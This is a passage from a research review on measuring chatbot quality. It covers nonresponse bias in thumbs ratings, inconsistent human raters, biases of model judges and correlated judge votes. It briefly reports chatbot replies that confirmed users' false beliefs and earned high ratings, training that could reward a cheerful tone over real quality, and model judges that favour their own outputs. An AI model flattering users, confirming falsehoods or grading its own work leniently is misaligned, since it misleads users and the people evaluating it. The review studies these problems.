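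Suppose users have 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and find 700 of them satisfactory. If they press a feedback button after 2% of the satisfactory conversations and 1% of the others, the developer receives 14 positive ratings and 3 negative ones. The positive share is 14 out of 17, or 82%, while the true share is 70%. In the formula, the mean response probability is 0.017 and the covariance is 0.014 − 0.017 × 0.7, or 0.0021. Dividing the covariance by the mean response probability gives an error of 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

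A million conversations would produce about 17,000 ratings, and 82% of them would still be positive. Raising the response rates to 20% and 10% would also leave the error unchanged, because the covariance and the mean response probability would both rise tenfold. A higher response rate limits how large the error can be, but it reduces the error only if it narrows the relative gap between the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied people.

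The error also makes good and bad systems look more alike. If satisfied users are twice as likely to respond, a system that satisfies 90% of users appears to satisfy 95%, while one that satisfies 50% appears to satisfy 67%. The true difference of 40 points shrinks to 28.

### Silence on eBay

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used missing feedback as evidence about sellers. Buyers on eBay could leave positive, neutral or negative feedback, or none. The median seller had a perfect score, but eBay calculated that score only from the feedback buyers had left. Nosko and Tadelis suspected that many buyers who left no feedback had been disappointed and wanted to avoid a dispute with the seller.

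They therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those without feedback. The median seller scored 67% on this measure. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. One receives 80 positive ratings and 1 negative, and the other receives 40 positive ratings and no negatives. The usual method, which leaves out sales without feedback, gives the first seller 99% and the second 100%. Including those sales changes the scores to 80% and 40%.

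Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure in a large experiment by placing sellers with higher scores more prominently in some buyers' search results. Those buyers were more likely to return to eBay, which suggests that missing ratings contained information about quality.

Missing feedback on eBay was informative partly because satisfied buyers usually left feedback. Satisfied chatbot users rarely do, so a missing thumbs-up is much weaker evidence about any one conversation. Counting positive ratings per conversation could still help a developer compare two versions of a chatbot, if the buttons and the users stay the same.

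### Thumbs and complaints

Published response rates for feedback buttons are very low. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so the rates may differ among occasional users. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of the reports produced by Asta, a set of AI research tools.

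Users' typed feedback looks more negative than their thumbs ratings. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues report that roughly three-quarters of thumbs ratings for Claude were positive in October and November 2024. But when Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the developers' messages, they found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found that negative feedback was common in the later turns of public chatbot conversations, while positive feedback was rare.

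These figures come from different products, so they don't show that the same people praise with buttons and complain in words. But it makes sense that complaints dominate the text, because a user who needs a better answer has to explain what was wrong with the last one, while a satisfied user can leave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives this explanation for finding positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages.

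A user who complains may still be satisfied overall. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examined two product surveys in which many people gave high ratings and then wrote negative comments. They may have liked the product and hoped the company would fix a particular fault. Counting complaints would underestimate their satisfaction, whereas counting thumbs ratings may overestimate satisfaction among chatbot users.

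The design of the feedback form can also affect who answers. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed feedback forms in 32 AI products in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* and found that the forms were often hard to find and used unclear terms. When they tested their own prototype with 13 eBay users, some passed over the thumbs buttons when they had a serious problem to report. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but some of the worst failures may never appear in the thumbs data.

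A change in who responds can therefore look like a change in quality. Suppose a new version of the chatbot in the earlier example still satisfies users in 700 of 1,000 conversations, but its cheerful tone leads 3% of satisfied users to respond instead of 2%. The developer now receives 21 positive ratings and 3 negative ones, and the positive share rises from 82% to 87.5%. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, could reward such a change even though it didn't satisfy any more users.

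Ratings can also be missing because of timing. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations in which Claude's replies could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a false belief. Users rated these conversations above average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had already acted on Claude's judgement or adopted its values in a way that distorted their own, and these users often expressed regret.

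A user who presses thumbs-up and regrets the advice a week later is still recorded as satisfied. The study cannot show how often this happens, because it analysed single conversations from people who chose to rate them. It also could not compare these ratings with those the same users would have given a better reply.

Public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena have a similar gap. Their vote counts leave out visitors who read both replies and left without choosing. Suppose 60% of visitors prefer A and 40% prefer B, but 12% of those who prefer A vote and only 8% of those who prefer B do. A then wins 69% of the votes, and comparing responses in pairs doesn't correct for this difference in who votes.

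### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers often correct for nonresponse by giving more weight to groups that respond less. Suppose that students and professionals each account for half of the 1,000 conversations, and that 80% of students and 60% of professionals are satisfied. If 3% of students and 1% of professionals respond, whether or not they are satisfied, the developer receives 15 positive ratings out of 20, or 75%. Weighting the two groups equally averages 80% and 60% to give the true rate of 70%.

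This works because, within each group, satisfaction does not affect who responds. But in the original example, satisfied users respond at 2% and dissatisfied users at 1%, so 89% of students' ratings and 75% of professionals' ratings are positive. Weighting the groups equally gives 82%, almost the same as the uncorrected figure.

Patient surveys have the same limitation. Elliott, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Survey Mode, Patient Mix, and Nonresponse on CAHPS Hospital Survey Scores*, studied 7,555 respondents from 45 American hospitals. They found that adjusting the scores for patients' characteristics, such as age and health, already corrected any nonresponse bias that weighting could have addressed. But neither adjustment nor weighting can detect when one of two patients with the same recorded characteristics stays silent because of a bad experience.

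AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because they have a record of every conversation, including those without ratings. In the data from Google's coding assistant, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones. Developers could use such differences to give more weight to ratings from the kinds of conversation that users seldom rate.

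The correction depends on how closely these signals track satisfaction. Nam and colleagues' sentiment labels matched human labels in 75% of the turns they checked, and the correlation between a user's average sentiment and whether they later returned was only 0.15. The Asta researchers instead used clicks on links as a sign of success, since users clicked on at least 15% of one tool's reports. A user might click because a source looked useful, or because they doubted the report and wanted to check it.

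A developer could also ask a random sample of users and try hard to get an answer from each. If 100 randomly chosen users all replied, the result would usually be within nine points of the true 70%, while 17,000 voluntary ratings would give a precise but wrong 82%. In practice, some of the 100 would still refuse. Using a model judge to rate every conversation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because judges have their own biases and sometimes return no usable verdict.

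### People who answer without an opinion

Getting everyone to answer can produce answers with no opinion behind them. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews. If their opinions had been shifting gradually, answers given two years apart should have been more alike than answers given four years apart. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, answers were about equally alike over both intervals.

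Converse concluded that some people had stable opinions on that question and the rest answered as if at random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Zaller and Feldman offer a less severe explanation, in which people answer from whatever comes to mind and may have real but conflicting views.

Non-attitudes do limited harm to paired comparisons if raters who have no opinion choose at random. If a fifth of the labels are random, the effect is the same as if raters pressed the wrong button one time in ten. But raters with no opinion may instead choose by a visible feature, such as length. If a fifth of raters always choose the longer response and the rest split evenly, the longer response wins 60% of the time, and a reward model can learn that preference.

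### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The user scored this same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

It was one of 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same prompt, reply and model differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements people form on the spot from whichever consideration comes to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases suggested confusion or careless reading, and one seemed to be a real opinion that was still unsettled.

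These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in preference data, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The result also depends partly on the researchers' judgment that greetings and thanks give people no basis for a preference, which led them to classify all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. Some of these cases may have other explanations. PRISM showed people replies from several models at the start of a conversation, so a rater might score a plain greeting lower when a friendlier one appeared beside it.

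Estimates of how often people contradict themselves depend on which pairs count as similar. Ghafouri and colleagues report score differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs, or 20%. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, the figure was 55% of 43,933 pairs. The larger set may include similar prompts with different replies, which could deserve different scores.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

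| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Same person's ratings differ by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many individuals rated the two app prompts very differently, but most of these differences cancelled out, so the average ratings were almost the same. The differences did not cancel out for the reactor prompts, where the first wording averaged 15 points higher. But one researcher judged the paired prompts "equivalent", and some raters may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing a shutdown. Three pairs are also too few to treat 16.7% as a general rate for harm ratings.

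### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To see whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each harm theme, such as privacy:

Inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. Most raters averaged below 1, so their ratings were not simply random.

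A rater who makes careful distinctions can look inconsistent by this ratio. Suppose three privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who scores them 10, 50 and 90 has a high variance within the theme, while one who gives all three 90 has none, even though the first may be more careful. Someone who rates everything in an alarming theme as very harmful will therefore look consistent, which could help explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores on average.

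The researchers then simulated panels of five raters for each prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half.

The detailed results do not clearly match the headline claim that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of verdicts. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these 28 flips would be 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. Small panels are also unstable on close questions. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will agree with that majority only 59% of the time.

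The reported 13-point change in mean ratings is the difference between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If the halves contribute equally, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Removing raters can introduce the same kind of error as nonresponse. The earlier formula still applies if p is redefined as the probability that a rater stays in the data. If raters with lenient views are more likely to be removed, the remaining average will be stricter than the average view of the whole group. Removing their ratings is an improvement only if those ratings had no opinion behind them.

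Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model, which they call an open question. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so developers could not avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person. The inconsistency did vary with the theme, so it is worth checking the items as well as the raters. The researchers suggest leaving greetings and thanks out of preference data or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

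### "Don't know" options and repeated items

A "don't know" option lets people without an opinion say so. Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer one, because it also gives people with an opinion an easy way to avoid thinking. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half of the labellers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

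This suggests that labellers did not use the option to avoid work, but also that the option removed few non-attitudes, if there were many to remove. The result may be different for harder tasks. In another study that Eckman and colleagues cite, labellers marked relationships between entities in several kinds of text and could flag their labels as uncertain. They used the flag more often for some kinds of text, and the model also performed worse on those, so the flags helped to identify difficult material.

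Each "don't know" is also a missing rating. Leaving these answers out is harmless if the people who gave them had no opinion, but it causes nonresponse bias if they had a weak opinion that differed from everyone else's. Developers can report how often people choose "don't know" for each kind of item, so that readers can see when a result comes only from the few who felt able to answer.

Repeating items can reveal non-attitudes that raters don't admit to. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

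Suppose that a rater has a settled preference on a share s of response pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. Half of the coin tosses will match by chance, so the expected match rate is:

Match rate = s + (1 − s) / 2

A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time would therefore have a settled preference on 60% of pairs. With 20 repeated pairs, someone who always answers at random will match on 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so the test usually exposes them. The test is much less precise for other raters. Someone with a true match rate of 80% could easily match on anywhere from 13 to 19 of the 20 pairs.

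Consistency does not prove that a rater has an opinion either. A rater who always chooses the response on the left will choose the same response when a pair is repeated, unless the order is reversed. A rater who always chooses the longer response will be consistent even if the order is reversed.

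## Model biases with no clear counterpart in surveys

Developers who use model judges often let a model judge its own responses, or call the same model repeatedly and count each verdict as a vote. Hospitals don't fill in their own satisfaction surveys, and no survey deliberately counts one patient's answer more than once, so the resulting errors have no obvious equivalent there, though many of the other biases that researchers have found in model judges do have one.

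### Two catalogues of judge biases

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines 12 biases and introduces CALM, a framework for testing them. Most of its tests make one change to a comparison, such as adding a fake citation to a response, and record whether the judge's verdict changes. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark Zhou and colleagues used to test length and formatting, also covers 12 biases, but the two lists only partly overlap. Neither paper makes the survey comparisons in the last column below, and some of these comparisons are loose.

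| What changes the verdict | CALM | JudgeBiasBench | Closest relative in surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | Yes | Yes | Response-order effects |
| Extra length | Yes | Yes | None direct |
| Citations | Yes | Yes | Deference to authority |
| A claimed majority | Yes | Yes | Bandwagon effects of published polls |
| Emotional tone | Yes | Yes | Halo effect |
| Gender, race or other identity | Yes | Yes | Prejudice among raters |
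| A famous model's name | Yes | No | Halo effect |
| Irrelevant details | Yes | No | Context effects |
| Formatting, confidence or concrete detail | No | Yes | Halo effect |
| Agreement with the user | No | Yes | High ratings for granted requests |
| News that a response is a revision | Yes | No | Expectations set by a description |
| Overlooked flaws in reasoning | Yes | No | Careless reading |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Yes | No | None clear |
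| "Wait, let me think" between responses | No | Yes | None known |
| The judge's own authorship | Yes | No | None in ordinary surveys |

Zhou and colleagues would remove overlooked flaws from the list, because they call a wrong verdict a bias only if something irrelevant to quality caused it. A judge that misses a flaw has misjudged the quality itself. Reasoning before the verdict is also an odd entry, since it is a method of judging and usually made CALM's judges more accurate.

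Model judges' response to the phrase "wait, wait, wait… let me think about it" is a better candidate for a model-specific bias. Zhou and colleagues inserted the phrase between a better first response and a worse second one, so that the second could look like a correction of the first. Adding the phrase overturned between 7.1% and 33.7% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge. Models may have learned from written reasoning that a correction often follows "wait", but the experiment did not test this.

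A model bias can share a name with a human bias but have a different effect. People who defer to authority should trust a response more when it cites a source. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of CALM's tests and found that current judges often changed their verdicts when a fake citation was added to the better response, apparently because they held the citation against it. Some of the citations were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them. CALM's examples put the citation on the worse response, so a judge that distrusts it still prefers the better response and looks unbiased.

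Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original comparison twice, to see how many verdicts changed without any cue. If 10% change after a cue and 3% change on repetition, the cue accounts for about 7 points. They called a judge biased only if this difference was clearly above 5 points. By that standard, none of the five 2026 language models they tested was biased by response order, a claimed majority or a famous model's name. Emotional tone still affected them, although the emotional rewrites may also have made the responses less clear.

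Neither catalogue covers option-letter preferences, score shifts between model versions or sensitivity to typing errors. JudgeBiasBench also leaves out self-preference, and Lukassen and colleagues did not test it.

### Measuring self-preference

A judge has a self-preference if it rates its own responses higher than equally good responses from other models. CALM compares the average score a judge gives its own responses with the average that other models give the same responses:

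Error = |1 − judge's score / other models' score|

Qwen2 scored its own responses 7.64, while other models scored them 6.58, an error of 16.1%. ChatGPT's error was 8.9%, higher than Claude 3.5's 7.5%, but ChatGPT scored its own responses lower than other models did (5.21 against 5.72). The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so it also counts a model that underrates its own responses as self-preferring. Qwen2's result is ambiguous too, because a judge that scores all responses generously will score its own higher than other judges do.

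Comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with its scores for other models' responses removes general generosity, but the judge's own responses may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate quality from favouritism. In simplified form, their regression is:

Judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

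Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it, such as another Claude model when the judge is Claude. Both are 0 otherwise. The weight β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is its self-preference, and λ is its preference for related models.

Suppose people rate a judge's own responses 0.90 on average and another model family's responses 0.80. If β is 0.8, the difference in quality should produce a gap of 0.08 in the judge's scores. If the actual gap is 0.10, the remaining 0.02 is self-preference.

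Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this method to 5,364 responses from nine models. Three trained people rated each response on the relevant traits. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured responses from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between good models. A shift of 0.02 was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

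The estimates depend on the human scores measuring quality well. If people miss a real advantage in the judge's own responses, the regression counts it as favouritism. It can make the same mistake when the judge prefers features that its own writing tends to have, such as a certain style, and people don't share that preference. The results hardly changed after controlling for length or after replacing the human scores with scores from models in other families, but other differences in style may still affect them.

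### Favouritism or a hard question

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior response with another model's inferior response while keeping the better response the same. If the judge chooses its own inferior response 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

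The table shows their results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Qwen2.5 model, parameters | Chose own inferior response | Chose another model's inferior response | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
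| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose roughly at random, whoever had written the response, although the first column alone makes the smallest models appear to favour themselves most. The largest model made fewer mistakes but was about twice as likely to make one in its own favour.

Part of that last difference may still reflect quality. Roytburg and colleagues matched responses by whether they lost to a better one, but not by how narrowly. A strong model's losing response may be closer in quality to the winner than another model's, and therefore easier to choose by mistake. On AlpacaEval, three other language models judged which response was better, so some responses labeled inferior may not have been worse.

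Across 16 models and nine datasets, half of the self-preference results lost statistical significance after the correction. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, but its abstract appears to use the same figure for the share that survives the correction, so the results for individual models are safer to rely on.

### Recognition, familiarity and labels

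*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) discusses two explanations for whatever self-preference remains. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) instead proposed that judges favour familiar text, meaning text they can easily predict. This usually includes a model's own writing and similar writing by others. Familiarity could therefore also explain favouritism towards related models, or the preference for functionally similar models that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work.

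Chae and colleagues designed a task without any model-written prose. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other traits, without knowing which model had made each one.

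Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, or 0.003 without two judges that mostly gave two adjacent scores. In a further analysis of all ten, the average effect was not significant but judges differed widely, so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

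In a second experiment, the prompt labeled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Chae and colleagues used pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels.

| Actual source | Average score, "own" label | Average score, "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

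The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and the actual source made almost no difference. Six judges gave selections higher scores when they were labelled "own" and lower scores when they were labelled "other" than when they had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of "other" ones. The labels did not name a model, so a particular model's reputation cannot explain the effect.

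The experiment shows that information about authorship can bias a judge, but not that judges recognise their own text when nobody labels it. It is also weak evidence against the idea that judges favour wording they find predictable, because every selection used sentences from the same list and gave them little chance to do so.

Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with research proposals, which another model had rewritten to make their style more uniform. Labelling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered scores for feasibility, so the effect is not simply a preference for anything labelled as the model's own.

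Hiding authorship may not be enough to prevent self-preference in practice. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them, and revealing the models' identities slightly reduced the effect. Full medical answers contain many cues of style and content that a list of story elements lacks. A judge may also apply the standards it used when writing. If it favours cautious answers, it will probably write them and rank them highly, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own.

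### Human favouritism as a comparison

People often overrate their own work and favour members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. The label experiment resembles this group favouritism, because the word "own" alone raised a score. The causes may differ, however. A person may be proud of an essay, remember the effort it took or want to protect a reputation. A model judge that receives an essay in a fresh prompt has no memory of writing it and nothing obvious to gain from a high score.

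When a model prefers its own unlabelled outputs, a closer human parallel is a teacher who marks anonymous essays and prefers those written in the teacher's own style. The teacher can have this preference without feeling pride or recognizing who wrote an essay. Removing names would not change the preference, which suggests that the model's bias needs a different remedy.

Neither case closely matches a satisfaction survey. Patients rate a hospital that other people run, and a survey that let nurses rate their own ward would have a conflict of interest. Organisations usually handle such conflicts by choosing a different judge. Developers can do the same, but they need to exclude related models as well as the model itself, and a judge from another developer may still share the model's preferences and mistakes.

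### Votes that share their mistakes

Adding respondents makes a survey average more precise because their random errors partly cancel out. The benefit shrinks when the errors are correlated. Suppose n votes each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

Variance = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent votes, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² / n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent votes that would be equally precise:

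Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.95), or about 1.05, independent votes. Even with an unlimited number of votes, the equivalent would be only 1 / 0.95, which is also about 1.05.

This formula comes from survey sampling, so survey researchers know the problem well. Nine patients on the same ward share nurses and a noisy corridor, so their ratings will be somewhat alike. But if the correlation between their ratings is 0.05, the nine still count as 6.4 independent patients. Repeated calls to one model are an extreme case, similar to asking one patient the same question nine times, which surveys avoid.

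In their 2026 audit of judge reliability, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated calls. They called each judge several times with a setting that adds randomness and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, the error correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. A judge with a high correlation can still be accurate, but it tends to repeat the same verdict, right or wrong, so asking again adds little.

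The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These figures alone are weak evidence about whether its votes are dependent, because independent votes would not help a judge that is right less than half the time either. With five independent votes, its expected accuracy would fall to about 43%. Predictions for all the repeated-vote juries are better evidence. A formula that assumed independence missed their actual accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one that included the correlation between votes missed by 0.8.

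Repeated calls also do not remove position bias. In the swap test, 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts changed, which nine calls in the same order would not reveal.

Replacing the judge with a newer or larger model did not reliably help. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or versions, only two showed a statistically clear gain, both when moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. Letting judges debate seemed to help more. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded "A" whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict, and it kept no log of these failures, so some of the gain may have come from later verdicts being easier to parse.

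### Panels of different models

Using different models reduces the correlation, but by less than one might expect from the number of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check product labels, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten open-weight judges, whose developers publish the trained models. The table compares these panels with nine repeated votes at correlations typical of Yang and colleagues' juries. The correlation in the last row follows from the number of effective votes.

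| Panel | Votes | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 judge, repeated | 9 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| One MiniMax judge, repeated | 9 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes makes results look too certain. Suppose ten judges vote on 100 pairs of responses. If all 1,000 votes were independent, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. With 3.5 effective votes per pair, the margin is about 5 points.

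Whether a panel beats its best member depends on the task and the judges. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best judge, and it did worse than the best judge on two other datasets. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every individual judge. Developers may not know in advance which judge is best, so a panel can still protect them from choosing a poor one.

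Some of the shared errors in Kohli's study may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people and the study deliberately included items on which people were divided. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of it.

Adding a judge from a new model family usually helps more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so two judges from the same family were worth about 1.3 independent votes and two from different families about 1.5. Human checks should also include cases where the whole panel agrees. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, and a developer who sent only disputed items to human reviewers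 would have missed all 29 errors.

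## Testing whether models inherit biases from human raters

A model's bias may resemble a human one because the model learned it from human raters, but the resemblance doesn't prove this. The model could also have picked up the bias from its pretraining text or developed it independently.

The resemblance can also be superficial. If half of a group rates a service 1 and the other half rates it 9, a model that always answers 5 matches the group's average but nobody's opinion. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models' survey answers with people's and found a milder version of this problem. The models reproduced differences between experimental conditions reasonably well, but not the spread of individual answers. Comparing only averages would have made some of the answers seem much more human than they were.

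### Three tests of inheritance

The direction test checks whether people share a model's bias and its direction. If they don't, the model can't simply have copied the bias from them. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, for example, the human and reward-model correlations had opposite signs. The bias may still come from other people, such as those who wrote the pretraining text or rated a different dataset.

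The label test checks whether the training labels contain the bias. A bias that raters have may not appear in the labels. For example, if responses are placed on the screen at random, raters' preference for one side does not favour any kind of response. Labels can also contain a bias that the raters lack, for instance because a program produced some of them.

The training test checks whether the bias appears or grows when a model learns from those labels. Comparing the model before and after training is a weak version, because training also changes things like how well the model follows instructions. A stronger version trains two copies of the same model, one on the original labels and one on labels without the bias. Singhal and colleagues came close to this comparison when they balanced their data by length, and their mixed results suggest that the labels were not the only source of length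 bias.

### Nine models and five survey biases

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, applied the direction test to five survey biases. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and rewrote them in ways known to shift people's answers:

- **Acquiescence:** people tend to agree when a question invites agreement.
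- **Allow/forbid:** people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.
- **Response order:** people reading a list favour the options near the top.
- **Opinion floating:** some people leave the middle option when "don't know" becomes available.
- **Odd/even scales:** without a middle option, people move to the mild options on either side of it.

These changes produced 739 of the study's 2,578 question pairs. In the other 1,839, the researchers made changes that should not affect people's answers, such as typos and scrambled letters inside words. They collected 50 valid answers to each version of a question from each of nine models. The models, all now old, were three sizes of Llama 2, their chat versions, another model based on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5.

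The table shows the results for Llama 2 in percentage points. A positive number is meant to indicate a change in the same direction as in humans, and "ns" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Bias | Base 7B | Base 13B | Base 70B | Chat 7B | Chat 13B | Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 1.9 | −11.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 (ns) | 1.9 (ns) | 11.1 |
| Allow/forbid | −60.4 | −55.1 | −42.2 | −7.1 (ns) | −7.3 (ns) | 4.0 (ns) |
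| Response order | 24.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 | −9.8 | −9.3 | −0.5 (ns) |
| Opinion floating | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 | −1.3 (ns) | −0.2 (ns) | 1.6 |
| Odd/even scales | 1.1 (ns) | −3.5 | 12.2 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 26.5 |

None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five biases. Among those in the table, the base 70B model came closest, matching it on four.

The response-order results are hard to interpret. Under the printed formula, a model that always chose the first option would score either 0 or −100, depending on whether the letters refer to the original list or the reversed one, even though a human-like preference for early options should give a positive score. The main conclusion does not depend on these results, however. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo moved significantly in the human direction on allow/forbid, by 25.3 points, and it moved in the opposite direction on opinion floating.

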